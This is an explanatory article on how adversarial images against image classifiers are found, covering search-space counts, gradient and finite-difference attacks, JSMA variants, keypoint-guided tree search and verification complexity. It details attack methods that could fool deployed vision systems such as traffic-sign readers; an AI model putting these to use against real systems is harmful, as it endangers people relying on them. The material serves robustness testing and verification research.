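# Searching for adversarial images through features instead of pixels

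## Why every pixel combination cannot be searched

An adversarial example is an input that is close to one a classifier labels correctly, but that the classifier assigns to a different class. The familiar examples are images. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a German traffic sign that a neural network classifies as "go right or straight". After a slight change to the image, the network classifies it as "go left or straight".

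Attackers look for adversarial images to use them. Engineers look for them to learn how fragile a network is before it goes into a car, and some want to prove that no small change to a given picture would fool the network. None of them can try every combination of changes, because even a small colour photograph contains more than a hundred thousand adjustable numbers, which can be combined in far more ways than a computer could test. Many methods therefore search a smaller set of changes, such as pixels near visually distinctive spots, patches of similar colour, or smooth patterns laid over the picture. How much this helps depends on the goal, since finding one adversarial image is often easy but proving that there are none can be extremely hard.

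### Pictures as points

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A 224 × 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so the list has 150,528 numbers. When these numbers are scaled to between 0 and 1, the picture is a point in a cube with 150,528 dimensions, and altering the picture moves the point. The difference between the altered picture and the original is called the perturbation.

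Pixels and dimensions are easy to confuse, which matters when people compare methods by how few changes they need. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) compares its method with one whose inventors had counted pixels. That method changed an average of 5.8 pixels on small colour images, which the paper could convert only to a range of 5.8 to 17.4 dimensions, because each colour pixel has three dimensions and any number of them may have changed.

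Four distances are in common use. L0 is the number of changed values, L1 the sum of the absolute changes, L2 their Euclidean length and L∞ the largest single change. A perturbation can be small by one distance and large by another. Changing one pixel from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to pure white gives an L0 of 3, an L1 of 1.4, an L2 of about 0.95 and an L∞ of 0.8. Brightening all 150,528 values in the picture by 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels, gives an L∞ of only 0.004, which nobody would see, but an L0 of 150,528, an L1 of about 590 and an L2 of about 1.5.

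Whether an image counts as adversarial depends on the chosen distance measure and limit. In the definition Wicker and colleagues use, an adversarial example is an image within distance d of the original that the network classifies differently. The search is targeted if it must produce one particular wrong class; otherwise, any wrong class will do. The distance is meant to approximate how alike two images look to a person, but none of the four measures does this well.

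### Access and queries

A searcher with white-box access has the network's parameters and can run backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks. One backward pass gives the derivative of the network's error with respect to every dimension of the image. A searcher with black-box access can only submit images and see the network's outputs. Each run of the network on an image is called a query.

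Black-box settings differ in how much of the network's output the searcher sees. In a score-based search, the network returns a number for each class, so the searcher can tell whether a small change has moved the picture towards the boundary with another class. In a decision-based search, the network returns only the winning label, which stays the same until the picture crosses that boundary. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes this label-only setting as much stricter.

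The effort of a black-box search is naturally measured in queries, because queries take time and can give the searcher away. Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) point out in *You Only Query Once* that a classifier's operator can lock out anyone who keeps submitting slight variations of the same image.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose a tester has a 224×224 photograph and wants to try every way of changing five pixels. To limit the choices, the tester uses only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. There are about 2.65×10^21 ways to choose five pixels out of 50,176 and 8^5 = 32,768 ways to colour them, which makes about 8.7×10^25 images. The table lists this count and some smaller ones, with the time each would take at 1,000 queries a second.

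| Pixels changed | Chosen from | Candidate images | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,176 | 401,408 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 50,176 | 8.1×10^10 | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 50,176 | 1.1×10^16 | 340,000 years |
| 5 | 50,176 | 8.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^15 years |
| 5 | 500 near keypoints | 8.4×10^15 | 265,000 years |
| 5 | 20 | 5.1×10^8 | 6 days |

In the fifth row, the tester considers only 500 pixels near keypoints. A keypoint is a distinctive location in a picture, found by a detector such as SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform), which also measures its size and how strongly it stands out. This makes the pool a hundred times smaller and reduces the number of candidates by a factor of ten billion, but the search would still take 265,000 years. To finish within a week, the tester would have to cut the pool to about 20 pixels, and would need a very good reason to rely on those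 20.

Counting only eight colours understates the size of the search. With all 16.8 million colours that an ordinary image file can store, the five-pixel count rises to about 3.5×10^57. Small changes can also be spread across the whole image. If every dimension may stay the same or move one level up or down, which is about the smallest L∞ perturbation an image file can represent, there are 3^150,528 candidates, a number with nearly 72,000 digits.

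A search can succeed in far less than 10^15 years. If one candidate in a million is adversarial, a tester who draws candidates at random will find one after about a million queries on average, or 17 minutes, whether the full collection holds 10^16 images or 10^25. The time needed depends on the share of adversarial images among the candidates that the search tries early. Confining the search to 500 pixels therefore helps if changes there are more likely than average to fool the network and hurts if they are less likely, however many candidates it removes. A restricted search still needs a good order in which to try candidates, and much of the difference between methods is in how they choose that order.

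Published estimates of the search space are larger still. Wicker and colleagues treat the search as a game in which each round picks a keypoint and then alters a pixel. They estimate that the tree of possible plays has roughly 50,000^100 positions (about 10^470) for images from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, and 1,000^20 (10^60) for the much smaller images in MNIST and CIFAR10. The base is roughly the number of pixels, and the exponent is the number of moves in the longest play. Both estimates are rough, and they overstate the number of different pictures because the tree counts the same set of changes once for every order in which a player could make them. Dividing by the number of orders reduces the ImageNet estimate to about 10^312, which is still far too many to search.

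The same paper places the problem in the class PTIME, which means a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the game, but the game is astronomically large. Wu and colleagues, who developed the approach into a grid search with guarantees, state that the time to solve the game exactly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the picture.

### Finding one with gradients

These numbers are not much of a barrier to a searcher with white-box access. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes the gradient of the network's error, which is the list of derivatives for all dimensions. It then moves the picture a short way in the direction that raises the error fastest, brings it back within the permitted distance if necessary, and repeats. Under an L∞ limit, each dimension goes up or down by the same amount, depending on the sign of its derivative. According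 to *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), a few such steps are enough in many cases.

An attack can work even with an inaccurate gradient. Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 random ImageNet pictures and changed each in a single step with an L∞ limit of 0.05. They gave a randomly chosen 20% of the dimensions the correct sign and set the remaining signs at random. This still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the pictures. If the network is roughly linear over that distance, the random signs largely cancel out, and the step raises the error by only about a fifth as much as the full gradient would. Adversarial images are evidently common enough near an ordinary photograph, for an ordinary network, that a search doesn't have to hit an exact point.

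### Ruling out all of them

A failed attack doesn't prove that there is no adversarial image within the limit, because the search may have ended in the wrong place. Ruling out every adversarial image requires a proof that covers a whole region of the cube, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method can do this quickly in every case.

The best-known result comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which studies networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. The search for an adversarial example under an L∞ limit has this form, because "every dimension lies within 0.01 of the photograph" is a set of linear constraints on the input, and "the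 score for left is at least the score for right" is a linear constraint on the output.

Katz and colleagues argue that this question is NP-complete. Roughly, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method for solving every instance would also solve a long list of problems for which nobody has found one. Checking is the easy half: run the network on the proposed input and look at the output. For the hard half they translate a classic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to choose values that make at least one item in every clause true. Each variable becomes an input that is 0 or 1. A negation becomes 1 − x. A clause with items q1, q2 and q3 becomes

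y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which equals 1 if any of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clause values, and the output constraint demands that the sum equal the number of clauses. Some input meets that constraint exactly when the formula has a solution.

Real inputs can take values between 0 and 1, though, and the original proof fails to exclude them. Katz and colleagues add a component meant to force every input close to 0 or 1. It computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and the constraint requires a result between 0 and ε. For an input of 0.5, both terms are zero, which the constraint allows. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) fixes this and other flaws in the proof, so the theorem still holds. It also extends the hardness result to networks with just one layer.

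The complementary problem, proving that no adversarial example exists, is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, over any input region with nonzero volume. Shrinking the permitted distance therefore does not remove the worst-case difficulty.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant paper on whether searching fewer dimensions would help. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each, so an exact method can check the regions one by one. With d input dimensions, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d). For a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, that expression is a million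 for two inputs and 10^15 for five. Froese and colleagues prove that, given a standard assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, checking every region is essentially the best possible method, so the dimension has to stay in the exponent.

A tester can restrict the search to perturbations that mix k fixed patterns in varying strengths. As a function of those k strengths, the network is still a ReLU network, but it has k inputs instead of 150,528. An exact answer is realistic when k is very small, but quickly becomes less so as k grows. The answer also covers only mixtures of those patterns.

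These are all worst-case results, and the networks used in the proofs are artificial. Real networks can be easier to check. Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, far fewer than an image has pixels. In principle each ReLU can be on or off, which gives 2^300 cases, or about 2×10^90. The program still proved several properties because it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs.

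Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, show the progress such programs have made. The competition gives them 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the collision-avoidance networks, though some of these questions originally took days or did not finish. Another 18 questions are about VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and allow changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 dimensions. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because full-sized ones are too difficult. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

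The contest's rules rely on the fact that finding an adversarial image is easier than proving that none exists. When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide the input that causes it, and the organisers check that input by running the network. For the miniature transformers, the proposers first ran a gradient attack with 1,000 random restarts and discarded every picture on which it succeeded, so the contest used only the pictures that remained.

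### Gradients without backpropagation

A score-based searcher has no backward pass, but it can estimate a gradient by finite differences. It queries the original picture, changes one dimension by a small amount δ, queries again, and divides the change in the error by δ to get one derivative. The full gradient takes one query per dimension, plus the query on the original picture. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes pictures of 299×299 pixels, Ilyas and colleagues put the total at 268,204 queries.

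*ZOO* (2017), an early black-box attack of this sort, uses a more accurate variant that nudges each dimension both up and down, which doubles the number of queries. *GenAttack* (2018) calculates the total as 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries for a single step of the attack. ZOO itself does not make all of these queries, because updating every coordinate at each step would be too slow on large images.

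Finite differences require many queries but, unlike enumeration, can be feasible. At 1,000 queries a second, one full gradient for a 224×224 picture takes two and a half minutes, and ten steps take 25 minutes. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so a hundredfold cut in dimensions makes each estimate a hundred times faster, which can make an impractical attack practical. The same cut reduced the five-pixel enumeration from 10^15 years to 265,000 years, a far larger saving, but the task is still impossible. Restricting the search therefore helps black-box attackers more than it helps anyone who wants an exhaustive check. Decision-based attacks are harder because a tiny nudge does not change the label, so these methods must first construct a quantity that does change.

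### Two meanings of "feature space"

Methods that avoid searching pixel by pixel often claim to work in "feature space", and the phrase has two unrelated meanings.

In one sense, a feature is a structure in the picture, such as a keypoint or a superpixel, which is a compact group of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph divided into sky, trees, grass and a cat. Software can compute these structures from the image alone, so a searcher with only black-box access to the classifier can use them.

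The other meaning concerns the network, where every layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, the activations of its neurons. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, treat each list as a point in that layer's own vector space, just as the picture is a point in the input space. Some methods search these spaces, including DLV, which explores regions of the hidden layers one after another. These methods need access to the inside of the network. They also have a problem that doesn't arise with keypoints, because a point in a hidden layer's space is useful only if some picture near the original produces it.

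From here on, an image feature is always a structure in the picture, and the word "activations" covers the numbers inside the network.

### Hard restriction and soft guidance

A search can use image features in two ways. A hard restriction excludes some perturbations entirely, while soft guidance allows every perturbation and affects only which ones the search tries first or most often.

Willmott and colleagues restrict the search to a small square tile of changes, which their attack repeats across the picture. With a 32×32-pixel tile on a 224×224 picture, the search has to choose 3,072 numbers instead of 150,528. But the tile appears 49 times, so changing one pixel also changes 48 others, and the attack cannot produce a perturbation confined to a single spot. They acknowledge that a small tile makes the search faster but may lower its success rate. The adversarial images that tiling still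 allows may also have to differ more from the original.

Keypoints alone would leave parts of a picture uncovered, so the keypoint game of Wicker and colleagues centers a bell curve on each one, with a width that matches the keypoint's size, and samples pixels from the combined distribution. It often picks pixels near a strong keypoint and rarely picks distant ones, but it can pick any pixel.

In practice, a softly guided search can behave like one restricted to chosen pixels. Along one axis, a bell curve gives a pixel ten keypoint-sizes from the centre only about 10^-22 of the peak weight. If no other keypoint is nearer, a search that only samples from this distribution will never try that pixel in any realistic time. The distinction matters most when a search finds no adversarial image. A tester who has tried every colouring of 20 chosen pixels knows that those pixels are safe under those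 colours, but has learned nothing about the other 50,156. A softly guided search could in principle cover them all, but a tester who stops it after a minute has no guarantee even for the pixels it favoured.

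## Ranking pixels by the network's own derivatives

An attacker with white-box access can use the network's derivatives to choose which pixels to change. Each derivative is the rate at which a class score changes as one pixel value increases, so it makes sense to try the values with large derivatives first.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack designed to keep the L0 distance small. They introduced it with a toy network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, with each input rounded to 0 or 1. When the first input is 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95, although both pairs of inputs round to (1, 0) and the correct output is 0. The derivatives are tiny where either input is close to 0, so searching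 there would mostly be unproductive.

### The saliency score

The Jacobian of a network with M input values and N classes is a table of N × M derivatives, one for each class and input value. It has 7,840 entries for a 28×28 greyscale digit and ten classes. JSMA normally uses the derivatives of the logits, the raw class scores that the network's last step (softmax) converts into probabilities.

Write Z_j for the logit of class j and t for the target class. For each input value x_i, the attack needs two numbers:

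a_i = ∂Z_t/∂x_i

b_i = the sum of ∂Z_j/∂x_i over every class j except t

The first is the effect on the target class and the second is the combined effect on all the others. The saliency score is

S_i = a_i × |b_i| if a_i > 0 and b_i < 0, and otherwise 0.

A pixel therefore scores only if brightening it raises the target and lowers the total of the other classes. Very few pixels pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs, adding the two pixels' a values together, and likewise their b values, before applying the tests. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1 and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each fails on its own, but the pair passes with a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of 26.55.

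The attack runs in a loop. It computes the Jacobian at the current picture, scores every pair of unused pixels, sets both pixels of the best pair to full brightness and marks them as used. Then it runs the network on the new picture and repeats these steps with new derivatives. It stops when the network outputs the target class, when it reaches the limit on changed pixels, or when no unused pixels remain. Papernot and colleagues call this a best-first search without backtracking, because the attack never undoes a change. Another version darkens pixels instead of brightening them.

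### An example with three pixels

In a simple example, a picture has three black pixels and a network has two classes, A and B. The logits are 5.2 for A and 1 for B, so the network classifies the picture as A. The target class is B. The network is assumed to be linear, which keeps the arithmetic simple because the derivatives stay the same as the pixels change.

| Pixels set to 1 | a | b | Saliency score | New logit for A | New logit for B | Answer |
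|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.7 | 4 | A |
| 2 | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.5 | A |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4.2 | 2 | A |
| 1 and 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 3.75 | 3.7 | 3.5 | A |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | 4.7 | 5 | B |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | A |

A search over single pixels would choose pixel 3, the only one with a positive score, and then get stuck. The pair search chooses pixels 1 and 2, which narrowly fails, and it cannot continue because only one pixel remains. Pixels 1 and 3 would have worked. In a larger picture, the attack would go on to a second pair and might change four pixels when two were enough.

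The derivatives are exact, so the mistake comes from the formula. The network's answer depends on the difference between the logits, but the score multiplies the two effects, so it favours pairs that have a little of both.

Using probabilities instead of logits would fix this example. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the target gains, the other classes lose. That makes b equal to −a and the score equal to a². The best pair is then the two pixels with the largest derivatives, so no pair search is necessary. Papernot and colleagues preferred logits because softmax can produce extreme derivatives, but the evidence on which works better is mixed. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, attacked digits with both versions, counting only the easiest target class for each image. The probability version changed 17.9 values on average, compared with 52.0 for the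 logit version. They then attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that leaves the probabilities with almost no gradient. On these networks, the probability version succeeded on 0.1% of the digits and the logit version on all of them.

### The cost of comparing pairs

A typical successful attack on a digit changes about 32 of the 784 pixels. There are roughly 8×10^56 ways to choose 32 pixels, but JSMA picks them in 16 steps, scoring fewer than five million pairs of pixels in total. Each score takes only a little arithmetic on derivatives the attack has already computed, so it requires no extra run of the network.

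Even after this large reduction, the number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of values. M values form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is 306,936 for a digit and about 1.1×10^10 for a 224×224 colour picture. The colour picture has 192 times as many values as the digit but almost 37,000 times as many pairs. Storing a four-byte score for each of its pairs would take 45 gigabytes. A program could process the pairs in batches, but it would have to repeat this at every step.

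In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) could not run JSMA's search over pairs of pixels on 299×299 ImageNet pictures because, by their estimate, each step would take about 2^36 operations, or nearly 70 billion. When they searched single pixels instead, the success rate dropped so far that they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet picture.

The attack's bottleneck is the pixel pairs rather than the Jacobian. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand for ImageNet, but the attack needs only the target class's derivatives and the sum of the other classes' derivatives. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, one backward pass for the target's logit and one for the total of the other logits give a and b exactly.

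### How well it worked

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits. They took 30,000 digits and tried to make LeNet misread each one as each of the other nine digits, for 270,000 attacks in total. Each attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, enough for 56 steps. The attacks succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the successful ones changed 4.02% of the pixels on average and took less than a second each. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

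The changes are easy to see as bright specks on a black background, but the attack only requires that people still read the digit correctly. Participants in an online study correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more pixels changed.

The 97% success rate depended partly on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) trained a slightly more accurate LeNet, and JSMA succeeded on only 87% of its test digits. On a less accurate version, it succeeded on 96.7%, close to the original result. They also found that the score is flawed because the sum b gives every other class equal weight, including classes whose probability is already zero and cannot fall. Weighting each class by its probability raised the success rate to 97% and cut the average number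 of changed pixels from 44.6 to 38.1. Also favouring pixels with more room to brighten raised the success rate to 98.7% and cut the average to 35.5 pixels.

JSMA gives soft guidance on location, since it can in principle choose any pixel, but it places a hard restriction on values, because the basic version can only set a pixel to full brightness. Wiyatno and Xu loosened this restriction with a version that considers both brightening and darkening, and every class, at each step. With full-strength changes, it altered 14.9 values per digit at an L2 distance of 3.04. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 per pixel, it altered 31.5 values, but the L2 distance fell to 1.71.

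### FastJSMA

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FastJSMA*, get rid of the pair search. Their attack is untargeted, which is an easier goal than the original's. It replaces the Jacobian with two gradients, which they call decoupled. Each is the gradient of a loss that compares the network's output with an invented one:

- For the suppression gradient, the invented output lowers the current class by 1 and can also raise one chosen rival class.
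- For the excitation gradient, it lowers the current class by 1 and raises every other class by 1.

The attack scales the two gradients, giving more weight to suppression, and adds them to get one score per value. It can then rank the values directly and change those at the top. To choose the rival class, it tries the most likely wrong classes in turn and stops at the first success. For N classes it tries about √N of them, which is 32 for ImageNet. According to Gao and colleagues, the computation grows in proportion to M²N for JSMA and M√N for their own method.

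They tested it on ResNet18, a common image classifier, and compared it with an untargeted JSMA and the probability-weighted version from Combey and colleagues. Each attack could change 8 pixels in a small picture or 196 in an ImageNet picture.

| Images | Attack | Success | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | FastJSMA | 44.0% | 0.34 ms |
| | JSMA | 43.8% | 11.8 ms |
| | Weighted JSMA | 51.6% | 8.6 ms |
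| | Random pixels | 7.6% | 0.003 ms |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | FastJSMA | 45.3% | 0.75 ms |
| | JSMA | 43.9% | 61.2 ms |
| | Weighted JSMA | 49.8% | 51.1 ms |
| | Random pixels | 15.3% | 0.003 ms |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | FastJSMA | 54.9% | 7.9 ms |
| | Random pixels | 3.0% | 0.008 ms |

FastJSMA was 35 times as fast as JSMA on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100, with about the same success rate. On ImageNet, both older attacks ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. The weighted version had the highest success rate wherever it could run, and it made smaller changes as measured by L2 distance.

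The source of the speed is less clear. Two backward passes would also have given JSMA's own a and b exactly, and Gao and colleagues do not compare their method with a JSMA that computes its scores this way. FastJSMA also seems to skip recomputing the derivatives after each pair of pixels, which JSMA does. Its running time rose only from 0.32 to 0.41 milliseconds when it was allowed to change 50 pixels instead of 2, which suggests that it ranks the pixels once and then works down the list.

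### Where the ranking goes wrong

A derivative describes what happens near the current picture, but JSMA moves a pixel all the way to full brightness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a limit on the resulting error. Let the margin be the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest of the others, and let g be its gradient at one pixel with C colour channels. Changing that pixel by v changes the margin by Δm, where

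|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2

and λ is a limit on how fast the gradient itself changes as the pixel changes. For a small nudge the error would shrink with the square of the nudge. A full pixel change gets no such help, so if the network curves sharply the prediction can be worthless.

The same paper measures how often this happens by stopping searches partway and testing every possible next pixel. On five ImageNet networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in the margin was between −0.21 and 0.04. On two of them, both trained to resist attacks, the top-ranked 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05, making the attack slightly worse. Most of the networks tested were trained to resist attacks, and the ranking may work better on an ordinary network for small pictures, although the correlation was slightly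 negative on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

One remedy is to use the gradient only to suggest changes. The attack in this paper keeps the number of changed pixels fixed, uses the gradient to help propose swaps, and accepts a swap only if running the network shows an improvement. Without that check, the attack failed on an additional 9 to 29 percentage points of the test images. JSMA has no such check and keeps every pair of pixels it picks.

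Pixels that looked best early in a greedy search may turn out to be unnecessary. *GreedyFool* (2020), a later greedy attack, removes such pixels in a second stage. Carlini and Wagner work in the opposite direction from JSMA, starting with every pixel free to change. They find an adversarial image with a small L2 distance, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until they can no longer find an adversarial image. On digits with a random target class, their attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for JSMA using logits and 45 for JSMA using probabilities.

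The 2026 measurements suggest why removing pixels works better than adding them. On the four attack-resistant ImageNet networks, the gradient ranked the pixels already changed far more reliably (a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with their true contribution) than candidates for the next change (0.06 to 0.12). But Carlini and Wagner's method is greedy too, and they say its final set of pixels may not be the smallest possible. It is also slow, taking Combey and colleagues more than an hour and a half to make nine adversarial versions of one CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 100 seconds for their own attacks.

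All of these rankings need gradients, and therefore white-box access to the network. An attacker without that access can train a substitute on the real network's outputs and attack the substitute instead. Combey and colleagues tried this on traffic signs, changing 5% of the values in each picture. An untargeted JSMA succeeded 98.5% of the time against the substitute but only 76.3% against the real network. *GreedyPixel* (2025) ranks pixels using a substitute and checks each change by querying the real network. Wicker and colleagues' keypoint game needs no substitute because it ranks pixels from the picture alone.

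## Searching around SIFT keypoints

Wicker and colleagues' program, SafeCV, uses SIFT to find keypoints. It treats the pixels around them as the best places to make changes, and tries changes there through a two-player game.

In the game the paper defines, each play ends when the network's label changes, and its result depends only on how far the image is from the original. The search could therefore run in the decision-based setting, where the attacker sees only the network's label. Without class scores to measure progress, a good guess about where to start matters a great deal.

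### How SIFT finds keypoints

The computer scientist David Lowe introduced SIFT in 1999 to recognise the same object in different photographs. The object may appear larger in one photograph than in another, so SIFT looks for spots that stand out at some scale and records that scale.

SIFT starts with a greyscale copy of the picture and blurs it by increasing amounts. Each blur replaces every pixel with an average of the pixels around it, weighted by a bell curve (a Gaussian). A wider curve removes larger details. Subtracting one blurred copy from the next leaves mainly the details that the extra blur removed, which are all roughly the same size. Each time the blur has doubled, SIFT halves the picture's width and height and starts a new series, so finding large details takes little computation.

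SIFT then looks for extrema in these difference pictures. It compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, and with the nine pixels at the same place in each of the next finer and coarser pictures. A pixel becomes a candidate if its value is higher than all 26, or lower than all 26. In a street photograph, the lamp of a traffic light might stand out at a wide blur, and a bolt on its casing at a narrow one.

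The true peak usually falls between pixels and between two levels of blur. SIFT therefore fits a quadratic function to the values around each candidate and uses the function's peak as the keypoint's position and scale. It discards candidates with little contrast. It also discards those on a straight edge, because their position along the edge is uncertain.

To match objects, SIFT also computes an orientation and a 128-number description of the pattern around each keypoint. SafeCV ignores these and keeps four numbers: the two coordinates, the size and the response strength. In OpenCV, the library SafeCV uses, the size comes from the blur at which the keypoint stood out, and the response comes from its contrast. Wicker and colleagues instead describe the size as the strength of the local gradient and the response as the keypoint's persistence across scales, but SafeCV uses the values OpenCV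 returns.

### From keypoints to probabilities

The next step gives every pixel a probability. Suppose there are k keypoints, and keypoint i has size s_i and response r_i. Its weight is its share of the total response:

w_i = r_i / (r_1 + … + r_k)

It also gets a bell curve centred on its position, with its size as the spread (the standard deviation). At a pixel p, a distance d_i from the keypoint, the height of the curve is

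G_i(p) = exp(−d_i² / 2s_i²) / (2πs_i²)

The probability of drawing p is the weighted sum of these heights, which makes the whole map a Gaussian mixture:

P(p) = w_1 G_1(p) + … + w_k G_k(p)

Wicker and colleagues print a product where this formula has a sum, which must be a mistake. The product of two bell curves of equal width is a single bell curve halfway between them, so two keypoints on opposite sides of a picture would send the search to the middle, where there may be nothing of interest. The weights would also have no effect, because they would only multiply every pixel's value by the same constant. The sum matches their description of the sampling, in which they first draw a keypoint according to its weight and then draw a pixel from that keypoint's bell curve.

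They also suggest computing the horizontal and vertical parts separately. This works for one bell curve but not for a mixture of them. With equally strong keypoints at (50, 50) and (150, 150), drawing the column and the row independently would put half the pixels near (50, 150) and (150, 50), where there is no keypoint.

For example, a 224×224 picture might have three widely spaced keypoints. Uniform sampling would draw each pixel with a probability of 1 in 50,176.

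| Weight | Spread in pixels | Likelihood of the centre, compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 300 times |
| 0.3 | 8 | 37 times |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 times |

The probability of drawing the pixel at the centre of the strongest keypoint is 0.6 / (2π × 16), or about 0.006. This falls to three times the uniform-sampling probability at 12 pixels from the centre, and to a tenth of it at 16 pixels. About 60% of draws land within 14 pixels of this keypoint, an area covering roughly 1% of the picture.

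The third keypoint has the lowest weight, but the search is five times as likely to pick its centre as the second keypoint's, because the third's draws fall in a much smaller area. A keypoint's response strength determines how often the search picks it, and its size determines how tightly the changes cluster around it.

### The game

Player I chooses a keypoint. Player II then chooses which values to change and whether to raise or lower them by a fixed amount. In the experiments, each move alters one pixel and sets all of its channels to their upper or lower limit. Player I then takes another turn with the altered picture. Play ends when the network outputs the target class (or, in an untargeted search, any wrong class), or when the picture's distance from the original exceeds the limit d.

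The reward is 1 divided by the distance, so an adversarial image with 5 changed values gets a reward of 0.2, and one with 20 gets 0.05. The same formula applies to a play that ends by crossing the limit, but its distance is more than d, so its reward is always lower than that of a play that succeeds within the limit.

The full definition of the distance has a second term meant to reflect human perception. SIFT runs again on the altered picture, and the term measures how much the new mixture differs from the old one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Wicker and colleagues leave this term out when they compare SafeCV with other attacks.

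Player II can have one of three roles:

- As a cooperator, it tries to get the highest reward, so perfect play finds the closest adversarial image that the moves can reach.
- As an adversary, it chooses the pixels and directions that lead to the lowest reward, and Player I can influence the result only through the choice of keypoints.
- As nature, it has no goal. It draws pixels from the mixture and picks a direction at random.

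The cooperator and the adversary give the two ends of a range of distances, and nature falls somewhere between them.

Player II cooperates with Player I in all of the experiments, so the "game" is an ordinary search in which each step has two parts. Splitting the steps helps to organise the search, because the program can learn which keypoints are worth visiting before it has tried many individual pixels. Wicker and colleagues also prove that the best next move depends only on the current picture, not on earlier moves. They derive safety guarantees from a fully explored game, but these guarantees need some correction.

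### Monte Carlo tree search

The possible plays form a tree, with the original picture at the root and a branch for every move. It is far too large to explore in full. SafeCV uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from programs that play board games, which builds a small part of the tree and estimates the value of each branch by playing on at random. Every node in this partial tree stores its total reward and its number of visits. The program repeats four steps:

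1. Selection: starting at the root, it moves down the tree, choosing a child at each node, until it reaches a node with no children.
2. Expansion: it adds the possible next moves from that node as children.
3. Simulation: from each new child, it plays on at random until the game ends. It draws keypoints according to their response strength, pixels from the mixture and directions at random.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the reward to the total of every node on the way back to the root, and adds one to each node's visits.

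After a set time, the program commits to the move with the highest average reward, makes the resulting picture the new root and continues. A user can stop the search at any point and take the best adversarial image so far. Each change in a simulated play requires a query to see whether the label has changed, so a play with 14 changes takes about 14 queries. The paper reports running times instead of query counts.

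Selection has to balance trying promising moves again against trying neglected ones. For each child, the program computes

average reward + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the parent and n the number of visits to the child. The second part is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried. Suppose the program has visited a node 20 times and has three keypoints to choose from. It has tried the first 12 times, with an average reward of 0.10, the second six times and the third twice, both with an average of 0.05. Their scores are 0.81, 1.05 and 1.78, so it tries the third again.

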